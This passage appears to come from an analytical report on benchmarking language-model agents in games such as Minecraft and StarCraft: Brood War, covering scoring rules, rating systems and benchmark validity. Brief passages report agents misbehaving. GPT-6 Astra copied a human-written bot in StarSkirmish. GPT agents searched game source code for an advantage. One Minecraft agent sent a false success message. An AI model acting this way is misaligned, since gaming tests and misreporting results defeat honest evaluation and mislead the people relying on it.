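Lanctot and colleagues recommend reporting an agent's worst result as well as its average. If an agent has an average margin of $m_j$ against each of $K$ opponents, their combined score is

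$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}m_j+\min_j m_j$$

The first term rewards winning by a lot on average, and the second penalises a heavy loss to any one opponent. The table applies this to matches of 1,000 throws of rock paper scissors.

| Player | Average margin | Worst margin | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288.2 | −3.7 | 284.5 |
| Phasenbott, a competition program | 232.3 | −111.7 | 120.5 |
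| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | −45.8 | 155.2 |
| Biopic, a competition program | 196.4 | −36.7 | 159.7 |
| Random choice | 0.0 | −9.3 | −9.3 |

Phasenbott has a higher average than Biopic but a more serious weakness, so its combined score is lower. Random choice has no real weakness, but it can't exploit other players' weaknesses.

An agent designed to avoid heavy losses may give up many chances to win. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same 43 programs to test strategies that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written as code. The paper's most elaborate search method produced strategies with an average margin of 50.5 and a worst margin of −25.2. A simpler method had an average margin of 159.8 and a slightly poorer worst margin of −37.7. Reporting only the worst case would favour the first method, even though its strategies gained much less from weak opponents.

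An agent's worst result against a set of scripts may also understate how badly it could lose. Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to exploit each of their 43 programs. The new opponents beat the programs by 420 points on average, compared with 316 for the strongest existing opponent of each program. A PillagerBench agent could likewise do reasonably well against every script and still have a serious weakness that none of them exploits.

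With few matches, the worst result can also exaggerate an agent's weakness. Random choice has a true margin of zero against every program, but the lowest of its 43 measured margins was −9.3, probably because of chance. A full PillagerBench evaluation has only 15 matches against each script, in three linked runs of five. The script an agent scores worst against may therefore be the one it was unluckiest against, and researchers would need to replay that pairing before treating the loss as a real weakness.

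## Other models and people as opponents

PillagerBench's scripts have a fixed level of skill, but a benchmark whose opponents are other language models gets harder whenever somebody enters a stronger model. *Agent Island*, a game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion with a single winner, relies on this to avoid saturation, which occurs when the best agents all score near the maximum and a test can no longer separate them. Its opponents also adapt, so there is no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

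The drawback is that a score depends on the opponents, so an 80% win rate means little without a list of them. Researchers also cannot exactly repeat matches against people, or against a model once its company withdraws it, as OpenAI will do with GPT-4o in January 2027. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### A field made up of models

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* has language models play live games of Brood War, the 1998 expansion to the original StarCraft. Their opponents are other models, running in OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code or Grok. Each system in the published top ten played 18 of the 171 matches, which is consistent with 19 systems each playing every other system once.

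Codex running the model Astra at its highest thinking setting won all 18 of its games, but Swerdlow judged that no model played beyond a beginner's level, so the perfect record shows only that it was better than the other beginners. Records in the middle of the table depend even more on which systems entered. A system that finished 9–9 by beating the nine weakest entrants and losing to the nine strongest would have finished 0–9 with the same play if the nine weakest had not entered.

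Swerdlow also reports that older models played as if the game were turn-based, and that opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models sometimes did the same, which he suggests may explain why some settings with less thinking did better. The results for two models at three settings are mixed.

| Model in Codex | Thinking | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
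| Astra | Extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra | Medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra | Low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| 5.6 Sol | Medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol | Low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

Astra did best with the most thinking and 5.6 Sol did worst with it, but Sol's three records are only one or two wins apart, which could easily be luck. Both models cost more per game at the low thinking setting, probably because they acted more often and each decision required another call to the model.

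### Keeping some opponents fixed

A contest can mix models with opponents that don't change. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a C++ program, or bot, that plays Brood War. Ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots joined nine competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Every bot played every other bot six times, for a total of 11,346 games. Scores are scaled so that the weakest demonstration bot gets 0 and Stardust, the best human-written bot, gets 100.

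The finished bots are scripts, even though language models wrote most of them. This solves much of the repeatability problem, since a saved bot will still run after the company has withdrawn the model that wrote it. The human-written bots also give later versions of the benchmark a baseline. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), published less than three weeks later, a model's score is its bots' average win rate against human-written bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots, so models can still score much higher on this test.

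The ranking changed even with fixed opponents. Claude Opus 5.5 roughly tied with GPT-6 Astra in the first version. In the second, it was one of three models that scored between 37 and 39, well behind Astra. Between the two versions, McPheeters replaced the common harness with each company's own, raised most models' thinking to the maximum and changed the scoring formula. Any of these changes could have caused the gap.

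The best predictor of a model's score in the second version was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots on the roster. Those bots also help determine the score, which raises the same worry about overfitting as PillagerBench does. Another possible explanation is that better models chose to practise against harder opponents.

### Bed Wars and the search for source code

Y Combinator, a startup investor, and Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI companies, set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Minecraft itself. They played Bed Wars, a popular contest in which each team protects a bed. Players who die come back as long as their bed is intact, so a team usually has to destroy the enemy's bed before it can eliminate the enemy's players. How a team should divide its effort between attack and defence depends on what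 the other team is doing.

The two models also met in Mindustry, an open-source game about building factories and defending them. According to ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, the GPT agents were more aggressive and better coordinated across the two games, and looked for source code that would give them an advantage. The Claude agents tended to form democracies, wrote to each other more formally and did not exploit the game's mechanics. These observations describe style and don't measure how much more often one model would beat the other.

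GPT-6.1 Sol's aggression may also have been a response to having an enemy. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents running the same model in an ordinary survival world for three hours, with instructions to build a thriving civilisation. Of their 34 deaths, 22 came during the first night. They lost only the gear they were carrying when they died, but they became steadily more cautious, huddled in shelters and set up a bureaucracy to ration food. Someone who saw only this run would probably not have predicted an aggressive Bed Wars team.

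When agents look for source code, it is a problem for the benchmark whichever side wins. An agent that reads the rules in the code may find a trick that no player could discover by playing, and one that finds the opponent's code can prepare a perfect counter. The harness for the Minecraft experiments lets agents write and run their own scripts, which gives them ways to win other than playing well.

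The StarSkirmish contest had a clearer case in October 2026. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reports that GPT-6 Astra copied a human-written bot, which was Stardust according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and let the model continue. A few hours later, he said that its repaired bot could beat top entrants. Stardust defined a score of 100 in the first benchmark, so an undetected copy could have scored about 100 without the model writing any strategy of its own.

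### A person on the leaderboard

KradleBench, which Kradle announced in November 2026, ranks people and language-model agents together on tests in five categories. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall. SethBling, a person known for his Minecraft videos, ranks second but is well ahead in combat.

An overall ranking like this depends on how much each category counts. Suppose a person scores 90 in combat and 60 in each of four other categories, while a model scores 50 in combat and 75 in each of the others. The model wins on a simple average, 70 to 66. If combat counts double, the person wins, 70 to about 67. Neither weighting is wrong, but the combat score is more useful for judging whether agents can fight.

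SethBling's result shows that at least one person can still outfight the agents, but he is an expert, and an average player might finish far below him. ALEM's human team was also unrepresentative, since its members had helped to create the game. To estimate how people in general compare, researchers would need to test a sample of players and record how experienced each one was. Testing a single expert is more useful for showing what is possible, particularly in combat, where a slow reply can be fatal and a practised human has an advantage.

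### Turning results into ratings

Win rates are a fair comparison only if everyone has faced the same opponents. Otherwise, a rating system can estimate each player's strength from who beat whom. The Elo formula given earlier for scripted opponents supplies player A's expected score against player B, $E_A$. After the game, Elo moves A's rating, $R_A$, towards the actual result, $S_A$:

$$R_A'=R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

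$S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. If an agent rated 1600 plays one rated 1400 and $K$ is 20, the stronger agent's expected score is 0.76. If it wins, it gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points. If it loses, it drops 15.2 points, about three times as much as it would gain by winning, which leaves it at 1584.8 and its opponent at 1415.2.

Only the difference between two players' ratings affects the predicted result, so adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. The same rating may therefore represent quite different abilities in different contests. In *LLM Skirmish*, where models write code for a strategy game, Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of 100 games and had a rating of 1778. An 85% expected score corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, so its typical opponent was rated somewhere near 1480.

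Updating ratings after each game gives recent results more weight, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving. A finished bot doesn't improve, so the order of its games shouldn't matter. McPheeters therefore fitted the first StarSkirmish ratings to all the games at once. The usual method finds the ratings at which every entrant's expected number of wins equals its actual number. This fails for an undefeated entrant such as Codex Astra, which won all 18 of its games in Brood War Bench. Its expected wins approach 18 as its rating rises but never reach it, so the best-fitting rating is infinite.

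Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed in the 1990s, deals with this by recording how uncertain each rating is. Every player has a rating deviation, RD, and the true strength probably lies within two RDs of the rating. In effect, Glicko replaces Elo's fixed $K$ with one that depends on RD. If the opponent's rating is known exactly, the formula is

$$K=\frac{q}{1/\mathrm{RD}^2+q^2E(1-E)},\qquad q=\frac{\ln 10}{400}$$

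If they lost the match in the example above, a newcomer with the usual starting RD of 350 would lose about 308 points, while an established player with an RD of 50 would lose only 11. RD shrinks as a player completes more games and grows again during a long absence. This growth is useful for people, whose skills may fade without practice, but less useful for a model that stays the same.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for Xbox, also tracks uncertainty and can rate individuals from team results. It describes each player's skill by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' strengths. Ignoring draws, the probability that team 1 beats team 2 is

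$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{1}\mu-\sum_{2}\mu}{\sqrt{n\beta^2+\sum\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the number of players in the match, and $\beta$ is how much a player's performance varies from game to game. With the standard $\beta$ of 25/6 and every $\sigma$ equal to 2, a pair with means of 27 and 25 would beat a pair with means of 25 and 23 about two times in three.

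Milani and colleagues needed only the one-on-one version for BASALT, but the team version would suit Minecraft contests in which models change partners. It assumes that a team's skill is the sum of its members' skills, which may not be true. ALEM's mixed teams coordinated worse than their members did alongside copies of themselves, and a sum of individual skills can't represent that difference.

Agent Island has several players and one winner, so it uses a different method, the Plackett–Luce model. In the standard version, a player with skill $s_i$ finishes first with probability $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, where the sum covers everyone in the game. With two players, this is Elo on another scale. Over 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 ranked first with an estimated skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 ranked second with 3.10. If those figures use the standard scale, GPT-5.5 would finish ahead of GPT-5.2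 about 93% of the time. The analysis is Bayesian, so it also gives a range of plausible skills for each model.

### When one number misleads

None of these systems can represent a cycle like the one that may exist among PillagerBench's food scripts. Language models add a further complication because one model often enters a contest several times.

Take the earlier example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and all three have the same Elo rating, say 1500. Now the organisers add two more copies of B, perhaps the same model at different thinking settings that turn out to make no difference. The copies split their games with each other evenly. A now has three opponents that it usually beats, and C has three that usually beat it. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings are about:

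| Player | Rating with one B | Rating with three Bs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1587 |
| B | 1500 | 1500 |
| C | 1500 | 1413 |

A now leads C by 174 points, although none of the players has changed how it plays. That lead implies a 73% chance of A beating C, but A wins only 20% of those games. Repeated entries are common: Brood War Bench entered both Astra and 5.6 Sol at three settings, and the first StarSkirmish field had five bots from every model. They don't distort the ratings if there are no cycles. A table of results for every pair would show any cycles, which a list of ratings can't do. Scoring every model against the same roster of outside opponents, as the second StarSkirmish version does, also prevents extra copies of one model from changing another's score.

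## What a small arena shows about ability in the full game

Ratings compare agents within one contest, but they don't show whether the contest measures any wider ability. Schipper and colleagues argue that researchers need an environment with both cooperation and competition to assess how well multi-agent systems adapt and generalise. PillagerBench scores come from two scenarios of two minutes each, so using them to judge ability in the full game is a large extrapolation.

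*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides validity into two conditions. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, more than an agent using GPT-4o, because some of the requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right response to them.

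A team that did nothing in PillagerBench would tie its 30 matches against do-nothing opponents and presumably lose the other 120. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate would be only 0.10. A program counts the mushrooms and meals, so a win means that the team actually outscored its opponent.

Whether the arena is a valid test depends on which ability it is meant to measure. The berries script has the best record in Dash & Dine even though the scripts cannot explore or make new plans, so success in the arena doesn't require open-world ability. But a person did the planning for that script, whereas a language model has to plan and write its own program from a description. A good score is evidence that the model can do this for a two-minute task.

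### Two scenarios, each with one layout

Playing more matches makes a score more precise for these two scenarios, but says little about others. Suppose an agent's true average margin varies between scenarios with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and its results vary between matches with standard deviation $\sigma_m$. If researchers choose $k$ scenarios at random and divide $N$ independent matches equally among them, the standard error of the overall margin is

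$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_m^2}{N}}$$

With $\sigma_s=6$ and $\sigma_m=10$, 150 matches in two scenarios give a standard error of 4.3 points. Playing 15,000 matches in the same two scenarios would reduce it only to 4.2, but spreading the original 150 over 20 scenarios would reduce it to 1.6. The value of 6 for $\sigma_s$ is an assumption, but a plausible one, because TactiCrafter's margin against the scripts at the start of the self-play tests was −8 in Mushroom War and 3 in Dash & Dine.

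Schipper and colleagues did not choose their scenarios at random. Readers who only want to know how agents do in these two games can ignore the first term in the formula, but it matters for generalising to competitive Minecraft as a whole.

Each scenario also has a fixed layout, which an agent can learn over repeated matches. After 20 Dash & Dine matches, one TactiCrafter team's list of actions included taking an egg from a chest at (−7, −60, 5). That entry would be useless if the chest moved. Most of the other entries name an item and rely on the control primitive to find it, so moving the potato field might not hurt the team much.

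A fixed layout makes matches easier to compare. Researchers could keep that advantage by generating several layouts, as ALEM does with its worlds, and having every agent play the same set. They could then measure how much an agent's score drops when its notes describe the wrong arena.

### The advantage of playing blue

The tested agent always plays red, so in Dash & Dine it has the longer walk to the berry bushes. If the bushes were ten blocks farther from red's waiter than from blue's, each round trip at walking speed would take red almost five seconds longer, and over six trips red would lose nearly half a minute of a two-minute match.

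This affects the four measures differently. A red agent that picks berries scores fewer points, $P$, than it would on the blue side. Its points difference, $D$, and win rate, $W$, are also lower, especially against the berries script, which gains from the short walk. The sabotage score, $S$, is less affected because its baseline comes from matches in which the script also played blue. The script's advantage is therefore in both parts of the subtraction and largely cancels out.

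Putting every tested agent on red does not make their scores fair to compare. An agent that grows carrots loses little because of where the berry bushes are, so it might outrank a berry-picking agent that would beat it in an arena that favored neither side.

The remedy is to play equally often on both sides. If $D_{\text{red}}$ and $D_{\text{blue}}$ are an agent's average margins on each side against the same opponent, then

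$$\text{fair margin}=\frac{D_{\text{red}}+D_{\text{blue}}}{2},\qquad \text{value of playing blue}=\frac{D_{\text{blue}}-D_{\text{red}}}{2}$$

If an agent loses to the berries script by six points as red and beats it by two as blue, its fair margin is −2, the average of the two results. In this pairing, playing blue raises the agent's result four points above its fair margin. The published result would show only the six-point loss.

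The scripts can already play on either side, as they did in their matches against each other. Researchers should swap sides between runs of five matches, since an agent that changed sides partway through a run would have notes about the wrong half of the arena. The standard three runs per script can't be split evenly between the sides. Four could, but that would raise the total from 150 matches to 200. A mirrored arena would remove the bias without extra matches, although the scores would no longer be comparable with the published ones.

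### Rules in the prompt and knowledge from training

The scenario description includes most of what agents need to know, such as crafting recipes, so they have little to discover. Providing this information is reasonable in a test of teamwork because an agent that has never read a Minecraft guide gets the same recipes as one that has, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of exploration.

Models can still bring outside knowledge to Dash & Dine. A model that already knows how to bake a potato can concentrate on the timing, and it may know tricks that the description leaves out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends testing such background knowledge separately and adjusting the scores for it. As with ALEM, changing a familiar rule would be a more direct test, and an arena has only a few rules to change.

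Prior knowledge from training is a bigger problem in the full game. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer. They present their run as a test of whether agents can turn that knowledge into working programs, not whether they can play an unfamiliar game.

Knowing a fact and using it at the right time are different abilities, though. Any guide to the Ender Dragon fight explains that crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon. The Gemini team opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes, but nearly eight more hours passed before one of the agents pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon's health. A short match with the rules in the prompt gives a model much less opportunity to overlook something it knows.

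### What a day-long game demands

The four Gemini agents had a one-paragraph objective and a randomly generated world. They lit a portal to the Nether within an hour and 42 minutes, but bringing back blaze powder, which they needed to find and open the End portal, took more than six hours. One agent burned to death carrying twelve portions of the powder, and a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items.

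Eyes of Ender fly towards the portal. To find it, an agent threw two from different places, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. That point was 1.3 km from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

The fight in the End took almost 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Once the agents understood what the crystals did, they stacked dirt to climb beside the pillars and destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours. The dragon died 39 minutes later. The whole run, on Easy difficulty, lasted 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which the agents used 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

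| Demand | Gemini team's full game | PillagerBench match |
|---|---|---|
| Finding resources | Searched an unfamiliar world | Used a small prepared arena |
| Length of plan | Thirteen dependent steps over 81 in-game days | A few steps within a tenth of a day |
| Recovering from loss | Had to retrieve or replace lost items | A new match starts afresh |
| Keeping records | Shared coordinates, lessons and warnings for more than a day | Notes from up to four earlier matches in a standard run |
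| Maintaining code | About 700 programs per player | Often one or two programs per player |
| Responding to an opposing team | None | Central, especially in Dash & Dine |

The run was also long enough to make building tools worthwhile. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function. A helper function that avoids the fault appears in 655 of the team's later programs. In a two-minute match, writing such a function might take more time than it saved.

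False records are also more dangerous in a long game. One agent's program sent a message reporting a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. Without the correction, its teammates could have spent hours acting on the false message.

GPT-6 Astra's attempt in September 2026 went wrong because of a single creeper explosion. Vals AI, which evaluates models, let it play for 141 hours through ordinary computer control. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra had stored its most valuable items in a chest near its bed, and a creeper blew up both. Astra lost its respawn point and the equipment it needed for the end of the game, and then spent several hours farming potatoes.

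A player who has lost everything needs food, so farming is a sensible first step. Astra may have kept farming because it had no good plan for what came next, or because the task was going well. These explanations are more ordinary than the lapse in motivation that Tom's Hardware describes. In PillagerBench, an observer couldn't distinguish either one from good play, because repeating one productive job for the whole match is often the best strategy.

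The article also says that Astra got further than any other AI system had. That was already out of date, at least for agents with more help from their software. Faldor and colleagues say the single Claude Opus 5 agent beat the dragon on September 15, the day before the article appeared.

### Why one long run is weak evidence

A full game involves more of the abilities people care about, but one run is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. A team with only a 5% chance of winning each attempt could still win its first. Gemini won on the first launch that Faldor and colleagues tried, so they did not pick the best of many runs, but the win could still have come from a favourable world or a few lucky escapes.

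If the creeper had exploded somewhere else, Astra might have finished the game, or it might have lost its equipment another way the next day.

The two runs cannot show which model is better at Minecraft. The Gemini agents worked as a team of four through Mineflayer, with planned routes and information about blocks they couldn't see. A lone agent using ordinary computer control has a harder task and no teammate to retrieve its items.

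Repeating a full game is expensive but feasible. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the Gemini team used about $520 of computing up to the victory at introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. Twenty similar runs would cost between $10,400 and $20,800 and could run at the same time.

A faster approach would be to start from a saved game. The Gemini team's server saved the world every five minutes, so researchers could load the moment when the agents first entered the End and have different teams fight the dragon from there. That would test one difficult stage many times without repeating the first 13 hours. However, the teams would inherit the original agents' equipment and notes, so the test would not measure whether they could have reached the End themselves.

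Even a single long run gives plenty of information about smaller events. For example, the 22% error rate comes from thousands of programs, so it is a good estimate for that team in that world. Other worlds may present different problems.

### PillagerBench against published criteria

The table applies some of the criteria from Zhu and colleagues and from Bean and colleagues.

| Criterion | How PillagerBench does | Possible improvement |
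|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Names task allocation, planning and adaptation, but does not define them precisely | Define each one and score it separately |
| Exclude unrelated skills | Scores also depend on coding and reply speed | Test coding alone with the same control primitives |
| Use representative tasks | Two handmade arenas | More scenarios and varied layouts |
| Keep some tasks unseen | Arenas and scripts are public | Hold some back |
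| Report uncertainty | No margins of error for the main results | Calculate them from whole runs of five matches |
| Analyse errors | Describes two matches in detail | Classify failures across all matches |
| Make the set-up reproducible | Fixed configurations in Docker | None needed |
| Show that the tasks are solvable | Scripts score points in both scenarios | Add a human baseline |

Most benchmarks have similar gaps. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% included a human baseline. Only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

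*Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI research agents, gives a fuller report. It goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist, reports how much scores vary between runs, and identifies the lack of a human baseline as the benchmark's main gap. PillagerBench also lacks a human baseline, but collecting one would be quick. Ten pairs of people could each play five matches against a script in a total of 100 minutes of game time. Their scores would show whether TactiCrafter's 46% win rate is poor by human standards or the scripts are hard to beat.

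A good checklist result wouldn't show that arena scores predict ability in the full game. Bean and colleagues treat prediction as a separate kind of validity, and testing it requires results from both the arena and the full game.

### Does a short test predict a longer one?

Ju and colleagues' MineExplorer results suggest that success on short tasks can predict which models will do better on slightly longer ones. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between success on single tasks and on linked tasks is about 0.95, calculated from the published scores.

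Results on single tasks were a poor guide to how often a model would succeed on linked tasks, though. If a linked task were a series of independent single tasks of the same difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6's 77.7% success rate on single tasks would imply rates of about 60%, 47% and 36% for two, three and four links. The actual rates were 33%, 21% and 12%. Harder individual steps may explain part of the drop, but the agent also had to work out steps that the instructions left unstated.

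The MineExplorer comparison favours short tests because both kinds of task used the same interface, software and three-minute limit. Memory hardly mattered beyond the recent past. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when it could see its last 20 images, and slightly lower with 50. In a game that lasts a day, an agent depends much more on what it records and can find again.

Near-perfect results in a small environment do not guarantee success in the full game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzles in which agents have to work out the goals for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The same model did not finish Minecraft in 141 hours. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning new rules more directly than Minecraft does, but in Minecraft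 a creeper can attack while the model is thinking, and nothing like that happens in turn-based puzzles. This is one model and one Minecraft run, so it does not support a broader conclusion.

None of the papers on PillagerBench, MineExplorer or the Gemini run compares arena scores with progress in the full game or with performance outside games. The published PillagerBench results could not support such a comparison, because they cover TactiCrafter with only three models, and three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six.

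A useful study would need more agents. With ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The second set of scores could come from EviCraft's one-hour task, which has 22 milestones in ordinary worlds and would be a practical substitute for costly full games. All the agents should use the same harness in both tests, because differences between harnesses could create a correlation by themselves.

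The study should also include an ordinary programming test, because coding skill alone may explain why a model does well in both the arena and the full game. If programming scores predicted progress in EviCraft as well as PillagerBench scores did, the arena would add little information about open-world ability.
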